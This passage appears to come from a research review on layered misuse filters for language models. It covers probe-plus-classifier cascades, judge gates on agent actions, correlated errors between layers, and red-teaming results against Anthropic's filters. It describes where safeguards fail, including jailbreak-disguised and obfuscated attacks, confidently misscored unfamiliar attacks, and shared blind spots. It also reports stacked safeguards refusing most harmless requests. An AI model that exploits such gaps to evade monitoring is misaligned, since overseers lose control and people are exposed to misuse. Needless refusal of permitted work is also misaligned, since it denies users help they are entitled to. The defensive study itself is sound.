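Fixed test sets leave out attackers who adapt, but they let researchers run each stage alone and together on the same items, which separates two kinds of gain. A cascade may make about as many errors as its best stage while using less computation. It may also discriminate better, catching more misuse at the same false alarm rate or raising fewer false alarms at the same recall. Only better discrimination makes the flagged stream purer. Experiments so far have found large savings in computation, but most of the improvements in discrimination are small or uncertain.

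### A probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues tested deferral on nine sets of text. Four were harmless: ordinary short prompts, ordinary prompts of up to a million tokens, short security questions, and longer conversations about security. The other five were cyberattack requests: short ones, very long ones, ones that emerged over several turns, ones disguised with published jailbreaks, and ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test sets differ from the development data. For example, they chose their thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts.

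The overall error score was a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarm rates on ordinary traffic, 5 for miss rates, and 2 for false alarm rates on look-alikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe scored 2.64%.

The cascade uses the two thresholds described earlier, so Flash classifies only the cases where the probe's score falls between them. To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with Flash classifying every case. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call saved. The error falls at first because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, then rises once the probe takes over cases that it classifies poorly.

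The lowest error came when Flash classified about 8% of cases, although an appendix gives the figure as 3%. This cascade had a lower error than either detector alone, and one that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still had a lower error than Flash.

The cascade clearly lowers cost, because the probe costs so little that the total depends almost entirely on how often Flash runs. The gain in discrimination is much less certain. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best one look better than it would on new data. Even the ranking of the two detectors depends on how heavily misses are weighted. When misses have a weight of 1 instead of 5, the probe has the lower error, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash.

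A more expensive second stage didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher error than Flash when used alone, and cascades ending in Flash beat those ending in Pro at every cost, even though the cost estimate ignored Pro's reasoning tokens.

The probe and Flash have different weaknesses, which a cascade needs. The probe missed 2.4% of the attacks disguised with published jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Flash can correct the probe's misses only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, because Flash never reads an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

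Kramár and colleagues also wrote eight alternative prompts for the Gemini classifiers. Some caught more attacks and others raised fewer false alarms, but none beat the original on both. Rewording the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other without improving discrimination.

Kramár and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025), with showing that a probe can screen conversations for a language model that takes more compute to run. They also cite a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which a probe and a language model together achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

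### Look-alikes in the Gemini results

The same experiment shows how differently a detector can treat ordinary traffic and look-alikes, which are harmless security questions that experts selected and labelled. In the table, the second-to-last column compares attacks with ordinary prompts, and the last column compares them with look-alikes. All rates are for short prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Attacks missed | Likelihood ratio against ordinary prompts | Likelihood ratio against look-alikes |
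|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | about 300 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | about 420 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% | about 130 | 3.5 |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | about 130 | 14 |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 9.74% | about 900 | 17 |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that improves programs by automated search. AlphaEvolve's probe has a likelihood ratio of about 900 against ordinary prompts but only 17 against look-alikes. All five detectors show such a gap, so a likelihood ratio measured on ordinary traffic greatly overstates how well any of them could work as a late stage in a cascade.

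Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of short attacks, so their false alarms can be compared directly. Flash raised less than half as many as the probe on ordinary prompts, but about twice as many on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Flash also flagged 19.67% of longer security conversations that never turned malicious, while the probe flagged 11.48%. A company that ranked the two on ordinary traffic would choose Flash, although the probe is better at the harder task of telling attacks from harmless look-alikes.

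The difference may arise because the probes' training data included harmless security questions, whereas Flash had only a written prompt. Viola and Jones gained from the same practice when they trained each stage of their face detector on the earlier stages' false alarms. Chance could also account for part of the gap, because the test set was small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 149 questions, of which Flash flagged 21 and the probe 10.

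Kramár and colleagues gave look-alikes a low weight because they consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. That is reasonable if a flag leads only to another automated check, but not if it leads to an account ban.

In a rough calculation, purity depends heavily on how much the two detectors' false positives overlap. Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless security questions that look like attacks, and the company acts only if both the probe and Flash flag an exchange. Kramár and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which is confirmation in series. If the two detectors err independently within each group, about 84 attacks, 95 look-alikes and 21 other exchanges get two flags, so purity is 42%. If each detector's error rates stay the same but Flash flags every look-alike that the probe flags, 671 look-alikes get two flags and purity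 is 11%.

### Averaging two scores

Cunningham and colleagues found a clearer gain in discrimination. Their test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get a model to give information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They excluded testers whose exchanges had been used in training, and a language model judged whether each answer was harmful. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When false alarm rates are equal, a detector that misses fewer attacks is better at distinguishing them, at least from ordinary conversation.

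One experiment compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text of the exchange. The larger classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the larger one.

Combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest improvement. Combining the probe with the larger classifier let through the fewest attacks of any pair, and far fewer than either did alone. The probe was the weaker of the two, so it must have helped by catching attacks that the larger classifier missed. Consistent with this, the probe's ranking of the attacks correlated less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's ranking did.

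The probe was trained on part of the same data as the external classifiers, with labels from a separate classifier that had scored each exchange. The most obvious remaining difference is that the probe uses the activations of the model writing the answer, while the external classifiers use only the text.

The pair does not work as a hard gate, in which both detectors have to flag an exchange. Each detector produces a logit, which is its estimate of the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and higher numbers mean that harm is more likely. The system takes a weighted average:

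combined score = w × probe's logit + (1 − w) × classifier's logit

Suppose the weights are equal and the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the average is 1.5 and the system blocks the exchange. A hard gate that required both scores to exceed 0 would release it, because the classifier's score is negative. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the average is −1 and the system releases the exchange. A strong score from one detector can outweigh a weak opposing score from the other. Averaging logits adds the evidence from both detectors, like multiplying the two protein levels in newborn screening.

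In the cascade, the probe runs on everything and calls the external classifier only when its own score passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the probe's score alone decides the outcome, so the external classifier still can't catch attacks that the probe scores too low. Above it, the cascade averages the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that this cascade let through fewer attacks than the larger classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. Since the external classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, this means it used only about 1% of what it would need to screen everything.

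A first stage that uses almost no compute makes a large difference to the total. An earlier two-stage system at Anthropic ran the smaller external classifier on all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. The first classifier used a third as much compute as the second, so it accounted for about 77% of the total. Even if it escalated nothing, the system would still use a third of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic.

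Cunningham and colleagues therefore report both kinds of gain, but the gain in discrimination has limits. They chose the weight w for each pair on the test set, which favours the pairs over the single detectors. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. A more serious concern is that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Holding false alarms at 0.1% of WildChat doesn't control the false-alarm rate on scientific requests, so the pair could be much better at separating attacks from ordinary conversation but only slightly better, or no better, at separating them from legitimate biology and chemistry.

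### Cascades that saved money but gained no accuracy

A larger comparison, outside misuse detection, suggests that a gain like Anthropic's is not typical. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested cascades on automated decisions in software, such as how to handle an invoice or which of 150 subjects a user's request concerns. The first stage was a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. If the highest probability fell below a threshold, a second model decided instead. They set each threshold on separate data, so the results were not inflated by fitting thresholds to the test items.

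The main comparison has 28 cascades, with either Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, or Jev, a commercial decision model, as the second stage. None was clearly more accurate than the better of its two stages alone. Eighteen cost more than running the second stage on every decision. The weakest first stages were so unreliable that, even at the best threshold, they escalated almost every decision, and several open first stages cost more per decision than Jev.

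The successful cascades saved money. One small model, this-that-model-1.0, had an accuracy of 86.3% on the 150-subject task. Escalating 30% of its decisions to Gemma raised accuracy to 94.2%, the same as Gemma alone, at 37% of Gemma's cost. Escalating 25% to Jev raised it to 92.7%, compared with 91.3% for Jev alone, at 43% of Jev's cost. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is eight decisions out of 600 and could easily be chance. Rafe and Das also cite an experiment by other researchers in which a cascade kept nearly all of a stronger model's accuracy for a little over half its cost.

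They explain these results with an identity that holds for any deferral system:

cascade accuracy = first stage's accuracy + escalated share × advantage of the second stage

The second stage's advantage is its accuracy minus the first stage's on only the escalated decisions. In the cascade that ended in Jev, escalating a quarter of decisions raised overall accuracy by 6.4 points, so Jev was about 26 points more accurate than the first stage on those decisions.

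For a deferral system to beat its second stage as well, its first stage must be more accurate than the second on the decisions it keeps. This is hard because the second stage is normally the stronger model and the kept decisions are mostly easy ones that both get right. In the same cascade, the first stage was ahead by less than 2 points on the decisions it kept. A deferral system therefore usually matches its second stage, and surpasses it only when the first stage has information that the second lacks. This-that-model-1.0 was adapted from a model trained on the 150-subject task, while Jev was not known to have had such training.

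The condition also applies to the Gemini cascade, with weighted error in place of accuracy. For the cascade to beat Flash, the probe must have made fewer weighted errors than Flash on the cases it kept. This is plausible because the probe was trained on cyberattack requests and outperformed Flash on several of the test sets.

Rafe and Das did find two cascades with clear gains when they used other second stages, but both combined fairly weak models. One paired Nimble-9B with Qwen3-14B and gained 2.2 points, at more than twice the cost of Qwen3-14B alone. The other combined two models that had poor results on the 150-subject task and gained 5.3 points, reaching 73.8%. Jev alone was more accurate than either cascade. Combining weak detectors can improve accuracy, as boosting theory predicts, but a better single detector may still be more accurate than the combination.

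On the same benchmark, a single detector did better than any of the 28 cascades. Rafe and Das fine-tuned a language classifier of under half a billion parameters on labelled examples of each task. It reached 95.3% on the 150 subjects and 79.3% on the workflow decisions, compared with 94.2% and 74.9% for the best cascade. A company with enough labelled examples of misuse may therefore improve discrimination more by retraining one stage than by adding another.

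Deferral also depends on the first stage being less confident when it is wrong, because escalating only the least confident answers leaves confident mistakes in place. On four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack, the decision models' confidence did little to predict whether their answers were correct. When Rafe and Das pooled these tasks and accepted only the most confident tenth of a model's answers, at least a fifth of those answers were wrong.

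Unfamiliar inputs can cause the same trouble. Rafe and Das gave the models 200 requests outside the 150 subjects, and set Jev's threshold so that about 5% of the ordinary answers it accepted were wrong. Jev still assigned 31% of these requests to one of the subjects with enough confidence to pass. The equivalent for a misuse filter is a new kind of attack.

These results have two limitations for misuse screening. Accuracy weights every mistake equally and doesn't measure purity at a low base rate. Rafe and Das also didn't require several stages to agree, so their results don't rule out gains from confirmation in series.

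### Whether a third stage helps

Experiments with three or more stages are harder to find. The most detailed is in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presents GuardChain, a pipeline for detecting jailbreaks. Its first stage is a set of text-matching rules. The second is LightGBM, a decision-tree method that runs on an ordinary processor and scores prompts by the frequencies of words and short strings of characters. The third is Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Each stage blocks the prompt, allows it, or passes it on if the score is within 0.15 of the midpoint. GuardChain therefore uses deferral throughout, and a flag from one stage is enough to block a prompt.

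Majhi and colleagues tested it on familiar, obfuscated and unfamiliar attacks. The familiar attacks came from the same nine sources as the training data. The obfuscated attacks were the same prompts with altered spelling and invisible characters. The unfamiliar attacks came from five sources they had kept out of LightGBM's training data. The table gives F1 for the first two sets. The unfamiliar set has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so the counts are more informative than F1 there.

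| System | F1, familiar attacks | F1, obfuscated attacks | Unfamiliar attacks caught, of 3,196 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | about 830 | 3 |
| Rules, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.942 | 889 | 3 |
| Rules, LightGBM, then Mamba | 0.911 | 0.942 | 1,286 | 7 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | about 3,120 | about 41 |

Adding the rules in front of LightGBM made the system faster but less accurate. The average time per prompt on the familiar set fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds because the rules settled 18% of prompts. The drop in F1 implies roughly 600 wrong verdicts among 5,924 prompts, compared with 199 for LightGBM alone. In a deferral system, an early stage's verdict is final, so an inaccurate first stage adds errors that later stages cannot correct.

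The third stage made almost no difference on familiar and obfuscated attacks because only 1.9% of the familiar prompts and 3.8% of the obfuscated ones reached it.

The pipeline did raise recall on unfamiliar attacks from 28% to 40%, but Mamba alone caught 97.5% of them, so the pipeline wasted most of its third stage's ability to find attacks. LightGBM had learned which words were typical of the attacks in its training data. When an attack used other words, LightGBM often scored it as clearly harmless, and the pipeline didn't pass it to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues call this "confident miscalibration". They had combined these types of detector because a related word-frequency classifier and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors on familiar attacks. Different errors help a deferral system only if the first stage gives uncertain scores to the inputs it misclassifies.

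The third stage caught more misuse but also raised false alarms from 3 to 7 of the 100 harmless prompts. On these counts, the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 9 to about 6, which makes the flagged stream slightly less pure at any given base rate. The change is uncertain with so few harmless prompts, but it shows no sign of the compounding that an enrichment cascade relies on.

Mamba's F1 on the unfamiliar set was 0.981, but a detector that flags everything would score 0.985, because 97% of the prompts are attacks. Mamba flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts, so its likelihood ratio was only about 2.4. Majhi and colleagues describe it as genuinely discriminating on this set, but it discriminates only modestly. Even on familiar attacks, LightGBM's recall of 96% and false alarm rate of 2.5% give a likelihood ratio of about 39, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.4% of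 its flags would be real attacks.

The savings were modest too. LightGBM cost an estimated $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba an estimated $6.80, a much smaller gap than the one between a probe and a language model. On the unfamiliar set, the three-stage pipeline cost about half as much as running Mamba on every prompt. The pipeline was also slower, taking 33 milliseconds per prompt on familiar prompts and 43 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 24 for Mamba alone on a GPU.

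Majhi and colleagues also tried a fourth stage, Granite Guardian, a two-billion-parameter safety classifier from IBM. Nineteen of the 5,924 familiar prompts reached it. On the unfamiliar set, it caught one more attack, for a total of 1,287, and false alarms stayed at 7.

The width of the uncertain band mattered more than the fourth stage. When Majhi and colleagues narrowed the band from 0.15 to 0.05 on either side of the midpoint, F1 on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.573 to 0.478, while results on the other two sets barely changed. They suggest that companies expecting many unfamiliar attacks should use a wider band or consult the third stage even when LightGBM is confident. Either change would reduce the saving that justified putting LightGBM first.

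## Measured error correlation between safeguard layers

Several recent studies have measured how often safeguard layers make the same mistakes. Most count shared misses, which matter most when any single layer can block a request. Purity in a series of screening stages depends on shared false alarms, and there is less evidence on those.

### Two judges and a rule layer

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied gates, which check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. Developers often use them because an agent with access to tools can delete a database in a single step. Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions. One was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were judges, meaning general chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes. Of the actions, 560 were labelled to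 be blocked, 379 to be allowed, and 180 to receive only a warning. Yang left the warning-only actions out of both error counts.

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would have got past both. In fact 1.3% did, or seven actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through, or 29 actions. When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, while the rules missed it 12% of the time.

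Yang converts these joint miss rates into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would miss as much as the real ones do together:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average is a geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3. The result would have been 2 if they had erred independently, because their joint miss rate would have been 0.105², and 1 if they had missed exactly the same actions. For the rules and the judge, the average miss rate is 11.9%, and ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) is about 2.06.

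A layer could also return "review", which passes the action to a human. The figures so far count a review as a catch, but the table uses strict scoring, which counts it as a miss because the layer has not stopped the action. The last column gives the score the same layers would get if their misses overlapped completely. That score is slightly above 1 because the layers' miss rates differ.

| Layers | Equivalent independent layers | With complete overlap |
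|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The last row is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five layers. The row for four judges is more certain because 19 actions, or 3.4%, got past all four. If the judges had the same individual miss rates but their errors were independent, about one action in 3,600 would have got past them all.

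Yang also counted the actions each added layer caught that the existing layers had missed. In total across the four possible sets of three judges, adding the rules caught 86 missed actions and adding the fourth judge caught 22, with some actions counted more than once.

A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted what it would add. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but added nine catches.

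### How far the rule layer's independence holds

Yang detected no correlation between the misses of the rules and those of the judges, but did not show that they are independent. Before collecting the final set of Claude verdicts, Yang set a test for independence. A pair of layers would pass if one layer's miss changed the odds of the other's by less than a factor of two in either direction, after allowing for sampling error. None of the four pairs passed, and for three of them the sample was too small to pass even if the measured odds had not changed at all. All four passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also passed.

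The rule layer was also much weaker on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections that its developers had used to tune or patch the rules, but 52.9% in a third collection, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure. Even if its errors were independent of the other layer's, a layer that misses half of the dangerous actions would only halve the number that get past the other layer.

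The equivalent-layer score is hard to interpret on that third collection. Rules paired with a judge scored between 1.75 and 2.05, close to the score for independent layers, but their miss rates were so unequal that they would have scored between 1.54 and 1.73 even with complete overlap. The collection also had only 87 dangerous actions, too few to separate the rule pairs from the judge pairs.

Yang then tested risky shell code collected by another research team, and every layer missed most of it. On a scale from complete overlap to independence, the rule pairs scored a little under halfway and the judge pairs scored between 11% and 19% of the way. Rules still shared fewer misses with a judge than another judge did, but their miss rates no longer multiplied almost perfectly, as they had in the first test.

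The scoring of "review" verdicts also matters. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges gave it on 2 to 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if reviews count as catches (the lenient method) and 9.8% if they count as misses. Switching between the two methods reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time the lenient method favoured the judge that chose "review" most often. The lenient method is right only for a company whose staff review these actions in time.

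The broad pattern held in a repeat with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Under strict scoring, rules combined with one judge again amounted to about two layers (1.88 to 2.18), while pairs of judges amounted to 1.20 to 1.37 layers.

### Judges from different vendors

In Yang's test, adding a judge from a different vendor did little to avoid shared errors. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, paired with each of the other judges, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers under strict scoring, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

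Larger studies outside misuse detection have also found correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in a set of 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

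The designer of a misuse filter needs to know how often its detectors are wrong on the same items. The rate at which two detectors give the same wrong answer when both are wrong doesn't show this if there are only two possible verdicts. Two detectors that are both wrong must then have given the same verdict, so the rate is always 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does work for yes-or-no verdicts. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

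similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For questions with more than two answers, the full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

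Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The models in both of these 2025 studies are now old, and exam questions are very different from misuse, but newer work finds the same overlap.

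Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At this correlation the number could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges a company added. Extra judges add little both by this measure, which describes how much information a vote contains, and by Yang's equivalent layers, which describe how often every layer fails at once.

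The three most correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average error correlation to 0.456.

Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap in their errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

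*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model agents in financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company. A possible reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that separately developed models seem to be converging on similar ways of processing information.

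A different kind of check may therefore be more useful than a different supplier. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Yang's rule layer fits this pattern, and it is weak on faults its rules don't cover. The probe that worked well with Anthropic's external classifier also used a different method from the classifier. However, Yang tested only text patterns and chat models, so it is unclear where probes and fine-tuned classifiers would fall between them.

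### Seven safeguards against an adaptive adversary

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards were a guard model (a fine-tuned classifier), two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, an added instruction that encourages refusals, and a method that votes over several altered copies of each prompt. An adaptive adversary faced each safeguard separately and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

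On Vicuna, the guard model provided nearly all the protection in a stack of seven safeguards. The adversary succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 3% with the guard model, and 65% with voting over altered copies. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlation between any two ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the adversary three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the correlations between those runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, with an average of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is less than the variation among the comparison runs. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that any particular pair shares a weakness, although it doesn't show that the safeguards are independent either.

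Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Controlling for how often the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the association on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2.

Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on the scoring and on which other layers defined a hard case. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The studies measure different outcomes and define difficulty differently, so there is no single figure for how much of the overlap difficulty causes.

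A high correlation can also arise because two layers do nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts from the adversary. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answer every time. They recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts to reveal such layers.

The guard model's strength depended on the adversary. A different adaptive adversary got past it 19% of the time instead of 3%. An adaptive adversary can make layers fail together by looking for weaknesses they share. Yang's test didn't include one, so a score of two equivalent layers is weak evidence of how the same checks would perform against such an adversary.

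### What happens when the layers are put together

Testing each safeguard separately overestimated how well the whole stack would work. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the six weaker safeguards, the adversary succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate results. This was still better than the 65% for the best of the six alone. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, none of which did better than its stronger member alone.

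The full stack also refused more harmless requests than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written as look-alike counterparts to the harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, Vicuna refused between 8% and 39% of them, and it refused 60% in at least one of these tests. With the full stack, it refused 83%.

If the safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, at least one would have refused 81% of them. Because their false refusals overlapped, the share refused by at least one in separate tests was 21 percentage points lower. Combining the layers more than cancelled this reduction, because the stack refused every harmless request that any single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse, plus 23 that had got through all the separate tests. Two of the safeguards change the instructions or the prompt, so later layers receive different input than they did when tested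 alone. The correlation identity therefore can't predict these extra refusals.

We can roughly estimate the effect on purity by treating every failed attack as a catch. The guard model alone then had a recall of 97% and a false refusal rate of 26%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The full stack had a recall of 98% and a false refusal rate of 83%, for a ratio of 1.2. Adding six layers made a refusal almost worthless as evidence of misuse. Both ratios would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, since the harmless requests in this test resembled harmful ones and the unprotected model refused 8% of them anyway. But the stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals.

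### Shared false alarms and purity

Confirmation in series, where a company acts only if every layer flags an action, has higher recall when the layers miss the same cases. Two of Yang's judges each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions. Requiring both to flag an action would catch 84% of the dangerous actions, compared with 80% if their misses were independent. We can't tell from the overlap in their misses how many harmless actions both would flag.

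In Yang's data, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge overlapped much more in their false alarms (correlation 0.305) than in their misses (about 0.06). Each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and they shared six of them. Independent errors would have produced about one shared false alarm.

If DeepSeek were used to confirm flags from the rules, this overlap in false positives would remove most of the benefit of the second stage. DeepSeek flagged 35% of the harmless actions that the rules had flagged, but only 5% of the others. It also caught about 90% of the dangerous actions. A DeepSeek flag following a flag from the rules would therefore multiply the odds of misuse by about 2.6, compared with about 13 if the errors were independent. If a flag from either layer were enough to block an action, the overlap would help slightly, because the two layers would stop 28 harmless actions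 instead of the roughly 33 expected with independent errors.

All six shared false alarms were look-alikes, harmless commands that resembled data theft or network probing. Yang warns against concluding much from six cases from one model family. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, which is encouraging for a series that combines rules with a judge. But a sample of 246 is far too small to prove high purity. Even if the sample had no shared false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, both layers would then flag about 120 harmless actions for every dangerous one.

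For the full set of 379 harmless actions, Yang reports only how many each Claude judge flagged, not how many the judges flagged in common. The counts ranged from 4 to 18 in the main test, but they were not stable. In an older set of verdicts, recorded as coming from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge flagged 6 harmless actions. When Yang repeated the test with the version fixed to Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 76, and its likelihood ratio fell from about 59 to about 5. The repeat delivered the tasks differently, and such a change could affect a filter's purity more than a modest correlation between stages.

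*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) counted how many false alarms five language models shared when they searched computer security logs for attacks. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. The paper suggests that combining different models might therefore reduce false alarms.

The result looks less favourable in the task that produced 14 of those 19. The models had to decide whether each section of a log showed an attack, and the part of the data where the shared errors occurred had 145 harmless sections. Two Gemini models each flagged about 80% of these, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17%, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini flagged 8% each. If errors at these rates had been independent, four or more models would have flagged the same harmless section about three times, not 14. Requiring four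 of the five models to agree would have produced 14 false alarms, slightly more than the 12 from GPT-5 alone. It would not have improved recall either, because all five models caught all five attacks here.

Requiring every judge to agree doesn't remove the errors they share, so unanimous agreement can be weak evidence. In Kohli's test, all nine model judges gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. These figures can't be used as purity estimates for a misuse filter, because Kohli's questions had three possible answers, none of them rare.

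In the security logs, the models' explanations for 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms relied heavily on suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Better training might teach a model to give less weight to names. In four cases, though, the activity was relevant to security and hard to label without knowing more about the organisation. For example, someone had turned off a system integrity check.

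## Red-teaming and production records of deployed filters

Unlike people who compile a test set, a company running a live filter usually doesn't know which items are misuse. Its production records show how much traffic the filter stopped but rarely how much of that was misuse, though they do put limits on the filter's purity. Companies also pay people to attack their filters, a practice known as red-teaming, and count the successes to see how hard the filters are to get past.

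### Four versions of Anthropic's filter

Cunningham and colleagues compare four filters on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The oldest used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second used a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. The third is the two-stage system from the previous experiments, in which a smaller classifier escalated about 10% of traffic. The fourth, built for production, is a version of the probe cascade that averages two scores.

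Red-teamers received eight questions and looked for one method that would get the model to answer all of them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. The maximum bounty was $25,000 at first and $35,000 later.

| Filter | Compute, relative to the oldest | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% range |
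|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003–0.021 |
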